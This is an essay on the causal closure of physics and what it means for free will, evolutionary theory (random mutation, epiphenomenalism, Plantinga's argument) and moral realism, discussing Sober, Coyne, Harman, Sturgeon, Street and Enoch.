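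Sometimes the physical explanation is the better one. If a seizure made Anna's arm jerk upwards, her wish for a taxi would not explain it. We can also give the wrong reason for a healthy person's movement. Anna might want a taxi but raise her arm to wave to a friend. Her wish for a taxi explains the movement only if she would have kept her arm down without that wish, and closure does not settle whether she would have.

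Some neuroscientists think that physical causes of action rule out free will. Sam Harris wrote that his choice of coffee over tea "was made for me by events in my brain". In *My brain made me do it*, List and Menzies (2017) trace this idea to Kim's exclusion principle. On this reasoning, an action is free only if the agent's mental states cause it. But brain states are already sufficient for the action, so by the exclusion principle the mental states do not cause it, and the action is not free.

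One answer uses the example of a sealed flask of boiling water that cracks. The exact motions of the molecules were sufficient to crack it, but the flask would still have cracked if the water had boiled with the molecules moving slightly differently, so the boiling made the difference. On this view, an intention can likewise make the difference to an action even though the exact brain state was sufficient for it.

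This reply is about the brain state that realises an intention, but Harris also worries about earlier brain activity that people are unaware of. However, an intention can have earlier causes and still make a difference to behaviour. The rain helped to cause Anna's desire for a taxi, and we still say that the desire helped to cause her to raise her arm.

Free will may also require that Anna could have done otherwise. In separate work, List argues that this question concerns people as psychology describes them. Many physical states of Anna's brain fit the same psychological description, in which she is wet, would like a taxi and has not yet decided whether to spend the money. Some of those states lead her to raise her arm and others to walk home. So even if physics is deterministic, both futures are possible given her psychological state. In List's view, agency and choice are real at the psychological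 level because the best explanations of human behaviour refer to them.

A critic will say that the second future looks possible only because the psychological description leaves out detail. A face-down card may be an ace for all the players know, but it is already one card or another. List would answer that psychologists need the idea of open choices to explain what people do, so it is not just an expression of ignorance. This is a good reason to count Anna's choice as real, but it will not satisfy someone who thinks a free person must be able to act differently with every particle in the same place. Nobody can do that if closure and determinism are both true, and if the outcome is a matter of physical chance, the person does not control it.

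## Closure and the explanation of evolution

Biologists don't mention closure when they explain how brains like Anna's evolved. Natural selection requires that organisms vary, that offspring inherit some of the variations, and that some of these variations help organisms survive and reproduce. These conditions could hold even if souls moved bodies, since selection would favour animals whose souls moved them away from lions. The philosopher Karl Popper and the neurophysiologist John Eccles, who defended interactionist dualism in a book they wrote together, accepted that humans evolved.

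One claim in evolutionary theory, that mutations are random, sounds like closure. If nothing guides mutations, it may seem to follow that they have only physical causes.

### What "random" means

When biologists call mutations random, they mean that a mutation is no more likely to occur because the organism would benefit from it. Mutations still have causes, including radiation, certain chemicals and copying errors. In a 2008 public lecture, available from PBS Wisconsin, the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober compared mutations to a roulette wheel. Over thousands of spins, the ball will land on odd in about the same proportion of cases whether a gambler has bet on odd or even.

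Sober then imagined the same test on blue flies that survive better if their colour matches their surroundings. A biologist puts thousands of them in red surroundings and thousands in green, and counts how many mutate to red. If mutations are random in the biologists' sense,

probability of a mutation to red in red surroundings = probability of a mutation to red in green surroundings.

In the early 1950s, Joshua and Esther Lederberg showed that bacteria can acquire mutations for antibiotic resistance before those mutations are of any use. They pressed velvet onto a plate of bacteria and used it to print copies of the plate, with every colony in its original position. The copies contained an antibiotic that killed most of the bacteria. The survivors appeared at the same positions on each copy, so they must have come from resistant cells on the original plate, which contained no antibiotic.

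Sober (2024), in *Mutation*, also argues that the higher mutation rate in populations of starved microbes is not evidence of guidance. A gambler who plays more rounds will have more wins and more losses, but the odds in each round stay the same.

### Hidden guidance

Sober argues that random mutation in this sense is compatible with God's having caused some mutations in order to bring about particular forms of life. Sober does not believe that this happened. The argument depends on what a theory of probabilities commits anyone to. Let C be the conditions that a theory mentions and H something that it leaves out. The theory may truly say that

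probability of E given C = p,

even though the probability of E given both C and H is different. An American roulette wheel has 38 pockets, 18 of them odd, so the ball has about a 47 per cent chance of landing on an odd number. That is true, although someone who knew the exact speeds of the wheel and the ball could make a better prediction. In Sober's terms, the statement about the wheel is true without being causally complete.

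Sober applied this to evolution in a letter to the biologist Jerry Coyne, who posted it on the blog Why Evolution Is True as *Elliott Sober responds to my challenge* (2012). Evolutionary theory gives probabilities but does not specify whether hidden factors, including supernatural ones, lie behind them. If a mutation occurs once in 100 million cell divisions, researchers who examine a trillion divisions should find about 10,000 cases, give or take about 100 by chance. The count would not reveal whether God had caused one of them.

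Closure bears on whether mutations are guided because it concerns the *complete* physical circumstances of a mutation. Evolutionary biologists work with far less than those complete circumstances, so their theory could be true even if closure were false. Someone who rules out guided mutations on scientific grounds is therefore relying on physics, or on a general record of failed supernatural explanations, rather than on the theory of evolution.

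Physics may leave less room for hidden factors than biology does. In *The Indeterministic Character of Evolutionary Theory*, Brandon and Carson (1996) argue that quantum uncertainty in a DNA mutation can greatly affect a whole population, and that John Bell's theorem excludes deterministic hidden variables behind quantum events. In fact, the theorem excludes only hidden variables that act locally. If Brandon and Carson are right, some evolutionary changes were a matter of physical chance, and a God who altered the odds would violate closure, as the will does in Papineau's case of the radioactive atom. In his letter, Sober sets quantum mechanics aside as a possible special case.

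In *Elliott Sober argues again that God might have caused mutations* (2012), Coyne replies that a bare possibility is not worth considering. Nobody can rule out tiny dragons that ignite the petrol in a car engine once in 10,000 firings, or a God who occasionally fixes a coin toss at the Super Bowl. The experiments already show that guidance cannot be common. Coyne adds that scientists stopped appealing to the supernatural because it had never helped them, not because a rule forbade it. This position is the provisory form of methodological naturalism.

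This is a good reply to anyone who believes in guided mutations because biologists have not disproved them, but not much of one to Sober, who wrote that his point was "not to suggest that we should believe in supernatural hidden variables". Part of his worry was that if biologists present evolution as an atheistic theory, an American court might decide that teaching it breaches the state's neutrality about religion, much as the court in *Kitzmiller v. Dover* ruled against teaching intelligent design. Coyne thinks that evolution is no more atheistic than the theory of chemical bonds, so he and Sober disagree more about tactics than about biology.

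Darwin had a similar disagreement with the American botanist Asa Gray, who promoted his theory but wanted to add that God steered the process. Darwin preferred to leave God out. The debate continues, and in *Could Darwinian Natural Selection Be Divinely Guided?*, Bergmann (2025) argues that God could have intended humans to exist and brought them about through random mutations.

### Why injuries hurt

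Other arguments run in the opposite direction, from the fact of evolution to a conclusion about the mind. In 1879, and again in 1890, William James used evolution against epiphenomenalism, which he knew as the automaton theory. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. What harms the body generally feels bad, and what benefits it generally feels good.
2. This match is too regular to be luck, and natural selection is the best explanation for it.
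3. Natural selection could have produced the match only if feelings affect behaviour.
4. So feelings affect behaviour.

To support the third step, James imagined an animal that enjoys suffocating. If its enjoyment affects its behaviour, it will keep its head under water and die within minutes. But if the enjoyment has no effects, the animal will come up for air like any other and leave just as many offspring. Natural selection would then not prevent animals from enjoying burns or finding breathing agonising.

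James admitted exceptions, such as the pleasure of getting drunk, but thought they involved things that are not vital or that few animals encounter. He quoted the physiologist Adolf Fick's remark that if the rivers ran with alcohol, people would by now either hate it or be able to drink it safely.

Popper and Eccles gave a broader version of the argument in *The Self and Its Brain* (1977). They asked why there is consciousness at all, whereas James had asked why feelings match what is good or bad for the body. A Darwinian should expect that consciousness evolved because it helped animals survive, which it could not have done without having effects.

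The broader version is easier to answer. The philosopher Frank Jackson pointed out in 1982 that the weight of a polar bear's coat does not help the bear survive. Selection favoured warm coats, and warm coats happen to be heavy. An epiphenomenalist can say that selection likewise favoured certain brain processes, and that consciousness accompanies them because of psychophysical laws.

James's own version is harder for the epiphenomenalist to answer. Psychophysical laws might link pain to the brain state that makes an animal pull away from a fire, but different laws could have linked pleasure to the same state. Animals would have behaved and evolved in the same way under those laws, so selection cannot explain why the actual laws make burns hurt. James thought that anyone who accepted this would have to believe in a prearranged harmony between feelings and the needs of the body.

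The size of this coincidence depends on how many laws link physical states to feelings. If a separate law governed each feeling, thousands of laws would all have had to turn out the right way. But perhaps one simple law makes every state that drives an animal away from something feel bad, and every state that draws it closer feel good. The epiphenomenalist would then have to accept only one fortunate fact. That law would still be unexplained, but every theory has some basic laws that it does not explain.

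A physicalist can accept James's conclusion, because physicalists hold that feelings are brain processes. Popper and Eccles thought that feelings are not physical, but evolution does not require this.

However, just identifying pain with a brain process does not fully explain the match. Suppose pain is the firing of one kind of neuron and pleasure the firing of another, whatever those neurons are connected to. Evolution could have wired the pleasure neurons to respond to burns and pull the hand away, and the animal would have survived equally well. The physicalist needs to say that a state is unpleasant at least partly *because* it makes the animal try to escape or avoid something, which would rule out any creature in which agony played the role of enjoyment.

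Interactionist dualists need a similar assumption. If pain makes animals withdraw only because of a contingent law, the law could have made pain attract them, and selection would then have produced animals that felt pain when they found food. James assumed that pain repels by its nature. This is plausible, but it does more than any other assumption to explain the match between pain and harm, and both physicalists and dualists can make it.

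### Can naturalists trust their own beliefs?

In an 1881 letter, Darwin wrote that he doubted whether anyone could trust the convictions of a mind that had developed from the minds of lower animals. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga turned this doubt into an argument against naturalism, first published in the early 1990s. Natural selection favours behaviour that helps an animal survive and reproduce, so it can favour true beliefs only if an animal's beliefs affect its behaviour.

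Plantinga thinks a naturalist has little reason to believe that the content of a belief, meaning what the person believes about the world, affects behaviour. If a belief is a structure in the brain, it moves the body through its electrical and chemical properties. In Dretske's example, a soprano's voice shatters a glass, and the meaning of the words she sings is irrelevant to the shattering. The content of a belief may be just as irrelevant to the body's movement. Closure strengthens this worry because the physical properties already seem to be enough to cause the movement.

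Let N be naturalism, which Plantinga takes to include the claim that there is no God. Let E be the claim that human minds evolved by the processes that biologists describe, R the claim that they are reliable, and C the claim that the content of beliefs affects behaviour. Then

P(R | N & E) = P(R | N & E & C) × P(C | N & E) + P(R | N & E & not-C) × P(not-C | N & E).

Suppose, for example, that the chance that content affects behaviour is 30 per cent, and that minds have a 90 per cent chance of being reliable if it does and a 20 per cent chance if it does not. The chance that human minds are reliable is then (0.3 × 0.9) + (0.7 × 0.2), or 41 per cent.

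Plantinga puts the probability much lower, or else says that nobody can know it. He argues that if content has no effect on behaviour, a given belief is as likely to be false as true. If a reliable person is someone with at least three quarters of their beliefs true, then a person with 1,000 independent beliefs has a probability of less than 10⁻⁵⁸ of being reliable, about the same as the chance of getting at least 750 heads in 1,000 coin tosses.

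Even if content does affect behaviour, Plantinga thinks that false beliefs could be as useful as true ones. He describes a prehistoric man called Paul who sees a tiger and runs away. Paul might run because he wants to live and believes the tiger is dangerous. Or he might think it is a friendly cat, want to stroke it, and believe that running away is the best way to do so.

Plantinga concludes that anyone who accepts both naturalism and evolution has a reason to doubt that their mind is reliable, and therefore to doubt everything they believe, including naturalism. He does not conclude that evolution is false, because he thinks God could have used evolution to produce reliable minds.

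One answer is that the content of a belief depends partly on what the belief does. Suppose that tigers, and hardly anything else, put Paul's brain into a certain state, and that this state makes him run, hide and warn his children. On several physicalist theories, those connections make the state a belief that a tiger is near. A state with such a history could hardly have had the content "there is a friendly cat" instead. If so, the coin-tossing calculation starts from the wrong probability. This is also the natural reply to the claim that content does nothing, since the connections that give the state its content make a difference to Paul's behaviour.

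Plantinga objects that the body is full of states that track things without being beliefs, such as those that regulate blood pressure. He is right, and physicalists still disagree about what must be added to such a state to make it a belief. But for his argument to work, he needs a reason to think that the content of beliefs is independent of what they track, so that their truth would be a matter of luck. The lack of a finished theory is not enough to show this.

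The case of Paul has a different weakness. Branden Fitelson and Elliott Sober pointed out in 1998 that selection can act only on variations that actually occur. Zebras run from lions instead of repelling them with machine guns because no ancestral zebra had a machine gun, not because machine guns would be less effective. Similarly, we can imagine a strange set of beliefs that would have saved Paul, but this does not show that any of his ancestors had a brain that produced it.

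Selection also acts on ways of forming beliefs more than on single beliefs. Paul's odd ideas about cats would have to keep producing the right behaviour when he met a snake, crossed a river or helped a friend who was being chased. Each new situation would require another false belief that happened to cancel out the last. Reliable eyes and memory are a much simpler way to stay alive. And since the same eyes and memory produce many beliefs, those beliefs are not independent, contrary to the assumption behind the figure of 10⁻⁵⁸.

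These replies work best for beliefs about concrete things, such as tigers and rivers. Naturalism is a belief about the whole of reality, and being right about that didn't help our ancestors survive. Plantinga could therefore retreat to a narrower argument, that naturalists should distrust their own metaphysics. This argument has some force, and it applies to many other abstract beliefs, including theological and perhaps moral ones. But people don't form all of their abstract beliefs by instinct. They use measurements, mathematics and criticism from others to correct errors they would otherwise make, and they check many of the results against observations.

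Fitelson and Sober also object to the step from a low probability to doubt. P(R | N & E) is the probability that our minds are reliable given only naturalism and evolution, but everyone has other evidence too. A particular hand of cards is very improbable given only that someone shuffled the pack, but that gives players no reason to doubt which cards they hold. Plantinga can answer that we have to use our minds to gather any other evidence, so it cannot reassure us once we doubt them. However, someone who trusts their mind because they believe God made it reliable also has to use that mind to reach that belief.

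### Are mutations gaps in physical causation?

Some writers argue that evolution shows physics to be incomplete. Assessing this argument requires distinguishing several things that people call chance. Pence, in *The conflation of "chance" in evolution*, distinguishes randomness in a sequence of results, unpredictability, causal indeterminism and causal processes that involve probabilities. An event can be unpredictable because nobody has enough information, even though its causes fully determined it. Physical circumstances can also fix an event's chance without determining whether it happens. An event would be a counterexample to closure only if physical circumstances did not fix even its chance.

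Bulle (2025), in *The Causal Closure of the Physical Challenged in the Light of Causality*, claims that mutations are counterexamples to causal closure. She accepts that the change in the DNA may be a matter of ordinary probability. But she argues that because the genetic code is "symbolic", the effects of the change on the organism do not follow from the earlier state of nature, even probabilistically. She calls such events "absolute coincidences" and says that the chain of causes is not transitive. On her account, the earlier state leads to the new DNA, which leads to the new function, but the earlier state does not cause the new function. New things, including minds, could then appear that do not reduce to what came before.

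The mutation behind sickle-cell disease is a good test of this. In a gene for haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, the DNA letters GAG become GTG, so the cell puts the amino acid valine in place of glutamic acid. People with two copies of the altered gene develop the disease, while people with one copy have some protection against malaria.

The letters GTG do not resemble valine, and in that sense the code is arbitrary. But a cell translates the code with physical equipment. Small RNA molecules pair with each group of three letters, and enzymes attach the matching amino acid to each of these molecules. Biologists have changed which amino acid a group of letters stands for by altering these RNA molecules in bacteria. This equipment, the haemoglobin genes and the mosquitoes that carry malaria all existed before the mutation occurred, and together they determined what the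 new letters would do.

Closure under law does not require causation to be transitive either. Let S₁ be the complete physical state before the mutation, S₂ a state just after it and S₃ a later state in which the change has had its effects. If each complete state fixes the chances of the next, then

P(S₃ | S₁) = the sum, over every possible S₂, of P(S₃ | S₂) × P(S₂ | S₁).

The earlier state therefore fixes the chance of the later one, whether or not we call it a cause. To avoid this result, Bulle would need to show that two identical cells in identical surroundings could have different chances of being affected by the same mutation. The arbitrariness of the code gives no reason to think so, and neither does the fact that the mutation and the malaria have unrelated histories, since the same was true of the falling slate and the man walking beneath it.

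### Evolution without laws

*No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* (Longo, Montévil and Kauffman, 2012) reaches a similar conclusion from the way physicists use laws. Before physicists can calculate what a system will do, they have to specify its phase space, the set of all the states it could be in. For a planet, these are its possible positions and momenta. The paper argues that nobody can specify the phase space of evolution in advance, because evolution keeps producing new functions and new ways to live. Without a phase space there can be no equations of motion, so no law entails what evolves.

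Their main example is the swim bladder, an organ that lets a fish float at a chosen depth. They say it evolved from the lungs of lungfish. Some lungs took in water, and a sac that held both air and water could then evolve to control buoyancy. The bladder also created a new habitat, and a worm or a bacterium might evolve to live only there. The bladder would not *cause* the worm to evolve, but it would make the worm's evolution possible, which they call "enablement". They say nobody could list every organ that might take on a new use in humans over the next three million years.

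They also point out that the universe has had time to produce only a tiny fraction of the possible complex molecules. There are 20²⁰⁰, or about 10²⁶⁰, possible proteins with 200 amino acids. If each of the universe's roughly 10⁸⁰ particles had made a new one every Planck time (about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds), they would have made only about 10¹⁴¹ by now. Which proteins exist therefore depends on history.

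All of this may be true, and it is a good reason not to expect a Newton of biology who could calculate the future of life. But biologists describe the phase space that keeps changing in terms of organs and functions. When the first swim bladder appeared, no particle acquired a new kind of position or momentum. A law can also govern a system that never visits most of its possible states, just as the law of gravity governs a planet that never follows most of its possible orbits.

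Longo and colleagues concede that their thesis allows physical explanations of organisms that already exist, such as "an ultimate physical account of the behavior of an existing heart". If physics can account for what each organism does while it is alive, including how its DNA mutates and whether it finds food or a mate, it is hard to see which step in the history of life it would leave out. The swim bladder that enables a worm to evolve is itself a physical circumstance, like the button-press in Gibb's example of the vase or the constraints that Ellis describes.

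*Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition* (2024) repeats the argument with an engine block. Someone who knows only that people use an engine block as a paperweight cannot deduce that it could also crack open coconuts. The paper concludes from this and similar cases that "We cannot explain the evolving biosphere with physics alone." But someone who knew the block's mass and hardness, and the strength of a coconut shell, could deduce from these physical facts that the block would crack the shell.

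*Biocosmology* (2022) more cautiously calls writing deterministic laws for biological evolution at least a "pragmatic impossibility" and notes that some people deny that such laws exist even in principle. The practical claim is compatible with closure, and the stronger one would conflict with it only if two planets in exactly the same physical state, with exactly the same surroundings, could differ in their chances of evolving a swim bladder.

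## Moral facts and moral knowledge if physics is closed

Closure also matters in metaethics, the part of philosophy that asks what moral judgements are about and how anyone could know they are true. Moral realists hold that some moral judgements are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Non-naturalists are realists who add that moral facts are not natural facts. G. E. Moore defended this view in 1903 by arguing that someone who knows every natural fact about an action, including how much pleasure it will cause, can still sensibly ask whether it is good. Its goodness therefore seems to be a further fact.

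A property can be irreducible without being non-natural. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism* points out that the basic properties of physics do not reduce to anything else, yet are as natural as anything could be.

### The causal objection

If physics is closed, non-natural moral facts seem to make no difference to what anyone says, does or believes. The argument runs as follows.

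1. Physics is closed.
2. Moral facts are not physical and do not consist of physical facts.
3. Physical effects do not routinely have a second, separate cause.
4. So moral facts have no physical effects.
5. People form and express moral beliefs through physical changes in their brains and bodies.
6. So moral facts do not affect anyone's moral beliefs.
7. Nobody can know about facts that do not affect their beliefs.
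8. So nobody knows any moral facts.

Here "physical" means of the same general kind as the things in today's physics, since Papineau's broadest reading does not exclude moral facts.

Together with the second and third premises, closure, the first premise, implies that moral facts have no physical effects. Many non-naturalists willingly accept this. The threat to moral knowledge comes from the seventh step, which is a claim about knowledge, not physics. Montero makes the same point about numbers, arguing that closure rules out knowledge of them only if knowledge requires causal contact.

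Non-naturalists have traditionally held that people have a faculty of moral intuition, which gives them direct access to moral facts. Suppose a woman sees a man beating a dog, intuits that this is wrong and shouts at him. If her faculty of intuition is part of her brain, a non-natural fact cannot affect it without violating closure. If the faculty is non-physical, perhaps a moral fact can affect it, but the faculty must then affect her brain to make her shout. Her shout already has a sufficient physical cause, so it would be overdetermined, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls implausible. If her intuition had no physical effects, she might know that the beating was wrong, but this knowledge would not be why she shouted.

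### The burning cat

Gilbert Harman (1977), in *Ethics and observation*, raised a similar problem without relying on closure. Someone turns a corner, sees children pour petrol on a cat and set it alight, and immediately thinks that what they are doing is wrong. Harman compares this with a physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton."

Both observers rely on what they already believe. But to explain the physicist's thought, it is reasonable to suppose that a proton really did cause the trail. To explain the other observer's thought, we need only the children, the burning cat and the observer's moral outlook, which is perhaps the result of upbringing. Whether the act really is wrong seems irrelevant. Harman also considers children who burn the cat *because* it is wrong. Even then, their belief that it is wrong explains their behaviour, and they would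 have acted the same way if that belief had been false.

This explanation would work just as well if the observer had a soul. Harman claims only that moral judgements don't seem to require a non-natural cause, and closure adds that no moral judgement anyone utters could require one. But an explanation can be worth giving even when there is a sufficient physical cause, as Anna's wish for a taxi shows. Harman therefore also needs to claim that appealing to moral facts never improves on a psychological explanation.

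### Depravity as an explanation

Nicholas Sturgeon rejected that claim. MIT OpenCourseWare's class handout *Sturgeon, “Moral Explanations”* (2009) sets out his test: if a fact is irrelevant to explaining an event, the event would have happened without it. But Hitler would never have ordered the Holocaust without his moral depravity. If slavery in the United States had been less bad, the movement against it would have grown more slowly. And if the children had not been acting wrongly, the observer would not have thought they were, because they would have been doing something else, such as petting the cat (Pomona College, *Ethical Theory Spring 2021*, 2021).

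Some judgements fail the test. A man who hates children and thinks any child having fun must be doing something wrong would have condemned the children whatever they were doing, so the wrongness of the act does not explain his opinion.

Harman could reply that Hitler's beliefs and desires explain his orders, and that calling him depraved adds nothing. On this view, the proper test is to remove only the wrongness and keep all the non-moral facts the same. The observer would then have made the same judgement. Sturgeon agrees that the observer would, but says the physicist is in the same position. If her theories were badly wrong and vapour trails did not indicate protons, she would still have thought she saw one.

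The two cases are not quite alike. If we remove the proton and keep only what happened before it fixed, there is no trail to see, but if we remove the wrongness and keep everything else fixed, the cat still burns. A dualist's pain raised the same question of what to keep fixed. Pain passes the first kind of test if laws tie it to brain states, and wrongness passes it if moral facts cannot change without some change in the natural facts. So Sturgeon has shown that moral facts and moral judgements often vary together, but not that wrongness contributes anything beyond the cruelty. That is enough for him because he thinks moral facts are natural facts, but a follower of Moore, who denies this, needs to show that wrongness makes a further contribution.

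Sinclair (2012) argues that expressivists, who think that moral judgements express attitudes instead of describing facts, can also use moral explanations. He treats these as "programme explanations", which explain an event by a property that ensures some more specific cause is present, as boiling does in the example of the cracked flask. If Sinclair is right, people can explain Hitler's crimes by his depravity without settling whether there are moral facts in the realist's sense.

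McGrath (2021), in *Moral Confirmation vs. Moral Explanation*, questions a different part of Harman's argument, the assumption that an observation supports only what helps explain it. A falling barometer is evidence of a coming storm, although the storm does not explain why the barometer fell. Similarly, observations might support moral claims that explain nothing.

### Street's dilemma

Harman took the observer's moral outlook as given. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) asks how people came to have their moral outlooks. Nearly everywhere, people think that they have reason to stay alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. Creatures with the opposite values would have left fewer descendants, because they would have endangered themselves and attacked their young.

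Street thinks that selection shaped moral judgements indirectly. It shaped simpler tendencies, which other animals share, to feel that a situation calls for a certain response, and these tendencies influenced what people judge to be right. If humans had evolved more like lions, men might have felt that killing another male's offspring was sometimes called for.

Moral realists must say how natural selection is related to moral truth. If the two are unrelated, people's values could match the truth only by extraordinary luck, because selection shaped those values. Careful reflection would help little, since people can assess some of their values only by relying on other values, which selection also shaped.

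Realists could instead say that selection favoured ancestors who grasped moral truths. Street calls this the tracking account and thinks it is bad science. On her rival explanation, the adaptive link account, parents who believed that they should care for their children tended to do so, and therefore left more descendants, whether or not the belief was true. This explanation does not need moral truths. It is also clearer, because non-natural truths cannot injure anyone, so it is hard to see how grasping them would have helped our ancestors survive. And it explains both why people hold values that many now reject, such as favouring one's own group over outsiders, and why nobody thinks that an object's being purple is a reason to scream at it.

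The dilemma relies on a naturalistic account of where values came from, which Street admits is partly speculative. It does not rely on closure, because selection could have shaped people's values even if souls moved their bodies. Closure matters if a realist says that reflection puts people in touch with moral truth. If physics is closed, a non-natural truth cannot have influenced the brain processes involved in reflection. But Street hardly needs closure against most non-naturalists, who already agree that moral facts cause nothing.

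Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the tracking account against its three main objections. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, responds to the evolutionary dilemma for moral realists by arguing that if a basic claim about value is true, such as that pain is usually bad, they can accept one horn, and if it is false, they can accept the other. Either way, evolution would give them no new reason to worry about moral knowledge.

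### Facts that were never meant to be causes

Many non-naturalists think the causal objection rests on a misunderstanding of their view. They never supposed that the wrongness of cruelty affects neurons, so they accept the first six steps and reject the seventh. An astronomer, for example, can know about an eclipse in the next century, although it has not affected her.

However, the astronomer's belief and the eclipse have a common explanation in the present positions of the Sun, Earth and Moon. Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, agrees that non-naturalists need an explanation of some kind. He thinks the strongest challenge to them is to explain why people's moral beliefs match moral truths that are independent of those beliefs. His answer is an evolutionary version of Leibniz's pre-established harmony, without God:

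1. Survival is at least somewhat good.
2. Natural selection favoured moral beliefs that helped people's ancestors to survive.
3. So selection pushed people towards beliefs that are at least partly true.

No moral fact acts on anything in this account, so it is fully compatible with closure.

The obvious objection is that the first step is itself a moral belief. Enoch can answer that nobody can explain why eyesight is reliable without relying on things people have seen. But a study of eyesight can also reveal its faults, such as the blind spot in each eye. Enoch's method would be much less likely to reveal that someone's basic values were mistaken. If Street's lions could do philosophy, they could start from the premise that it is good for a male to spread his genes, and conclude that selection had guided them towards the truth. Enoch's explanation is a good one if survival really is good,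 but it gives no independent reason to think that humans are right and the lions are wrong.

Worsnip also describes Enoch's positive argument for believing in such facts. Scientists believe in electrons because they cannot explain their results without them. Similarly, Enoch argues, people cannot deliberate without assuming that there are truths about what they should do. Someone deciding whether to leave a job is trying to find the right answer, not just to pick one. Enoch challenges his critics to say why a belief should be justified if we need it to explain things, but not if we need it to deliberate.

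One possible difference between science and deliberation is that electrons make the scientists' results more likely, so the results are evidence of electrons. People would deliberate in the same way whether or not there were non-natural truths for them to find. Deliberation may show what people have to assume, but that assumption could still be false, just as a climber may have to assume that she can jump a gap that is too wide for her. Closure strengthens this reply because it implies that at least the physical side of deliberation would go on unchanged without such truths.

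### The comparison with numbers

Numbers cause nothing either, yet few people doubt that 5 + 7 = 12. If people could know only facts that affect their beliefs, nobody would know arithmetic, assuming it is about abstract objects. The mathematician Kurt Gödel arguably believed in a faculty of mathematical intuition, but such a faculty would face the same difficulty as moral intuition.

Harman thinks mathematics is still better off than ethics. Physicists use mathematics to explain what they observe, so their observations indirectly support it, but they never seem to need a moral principle. Hilary Putnam similarly argued that anyone who accepts the best scientific theories should also believe in numbers. Hartry Field replied that physicists could in principle do without numbers. He rewrote parts of physics without mentioning them and treated mathematics as a useful fiction that makes inferences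 easier. Philosophers still disagree about whether this would work for all of science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Enoch's argument from deliberation resembles Putnam's and arguably faces many of the same objections.

Evolutionary explanations of mathematical and moral beliefs also differ. If an ancestor saw two bears enter a cave and one come out, believing that one bear was left would have helped her survive because one bear was left. This explanation is about bears, not numbers, but it would fail if the arithmetic were wrong. Street's explanation of why parents value their children works whether or not parents ought to value them. The comparison with mathematics is therefore a good reason to reject the seventh step, but it doesn't help much with Enoch's problem of why moral beliefs should match the truth.

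### Values as causes

The philosopher Graham Oddie takes the opposite view to Enoch's. He writes that "Values can affect us, causally", and that this is how people come to know about them (quoted in Chappell's 2007 review of his book *Value, Reality and Desire*). Oddie thinks that to desire something is to experience it as good, much as people experience a rose as red. On his view, people desire different things partly because they experience value from different positions, just as a nearby tree looks larger than a distant one.

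Chappell doubts that desire and the experience of value always go together. Shakespeare's Iago sees that Othello is good and hates him for it.

Oddie explains how values could be causes using Yablo's example of a pigeon that pecks at a crimson target because the target is red. Being crimson is a way of being red, so the two do not compete as separate causes. If being kind is similarly a way of being good, an act's goodness could cause someone to admire it without being a cause independent of the act's kindness. Closure under law would still hold, because the physical facts would fix both the goodness and the admiration.

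Anyone who understands what crimson is can tell that a crimson target is red, but according to Moore, someone could know every natural fact about an act and still wonder whether it was good. If goodness is a further fact in this sense, it is not related to natural properties as red is to crimson, and the objection from closure applies again. If it is related to them that closely, it is unclear in what sense goodness is non-natural. Oddie must also answer Street's problem by explaining why natural selection would have given people desires that respond to real value.

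### Moral facts as natural facts

Sturgeon's examples can supply a premise for a moral version of the causal argument. If depravity has physical effects, physics is closed, and those effects do not have two separate causes, then depravity is physical or consists of something physical. The argument needs both closure and the premise that moral facts have effects, and Enoch would deny that premise.

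Ethical naturalists accept the conclusion. They usually answer Moore by pointing out that someone who has never studied chemistry can sensibly ask whether water is H₂O, even though it is. Sturgeon and other "Cornell realists" treat moral facts as causes but do not expect to reduce each moral property to a single non-moral one, so they face Kim's problem of whether higher-level causes have any effects of their own. Frank Jackson instead identifies moral facts with facts that can be stated in purely descriptive terms.

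Harman's own example shows why such identifications are hard to find. A watch's goodness may just consist in keeping accurate time and serving its owner's other interests. But suppose a doctor could save five dying patients by killing a healthy one and giving them his organs. Most people think this would be wrong, although it might satisfy more interests than it frustrated. Harman thinks some more complicated natural fact could make it wrong, but nobody has specified it precisely.

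Street's dilemma also applies to naturalists. Suppose that what is good for Ann is whatever she would want herself to want if she were fully informed. Evolution then poses no puzzle, because if it had given her different desires, different things would have been good for her. But this makes value depend on people's attitudes, which realists in Street's sense deny. If goodness is instead a natural property that does not depend on anyone's attitudes, Street asks why evolution should have led people to identify the right property.

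This question remains open in recent work. Timothy Williamson's *Good as Usual* (2025) discusses groups who draw moral distinctions in different places. Two such groups may each speak truly in their own terms and still disagree about whose distinction is more natural. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, finds this convincing for scientific terms but thinks conclusions about what is good or what we should do are different. For example, a doctor who learned that killing the patient was "right" in one group's sense and "wrong" in another's would still have to decide what to do. Closure does not settle what she should do, since both properties could be perfectly natural.

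### Doing without moral facts

Naturalists can also deny that there are any moral facts, a position Harman calls nihilism. Extreme nihilists treat morality as an illusion. They have no moral knowledge to explain, but they have to say that slavery was not unjust. Moderate nihilists, including many expressivists, think that "slavery was unjust" expresses disapproval rather than describing anything, so they can still say it. But they have to explain why people call such statements true and speak of knowing them.

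Closure gives no reason to prefer nihilism to ethical naturalism. If cruelty is the natural fact that makes burning the cat wrong, it can affect an observer through light and sound, as other natural facts can. A nihilist would describe the light, the sound and the observer's brain activity in the same way as a naturalist, and would disagree only about whether any of these facts is a moral one.
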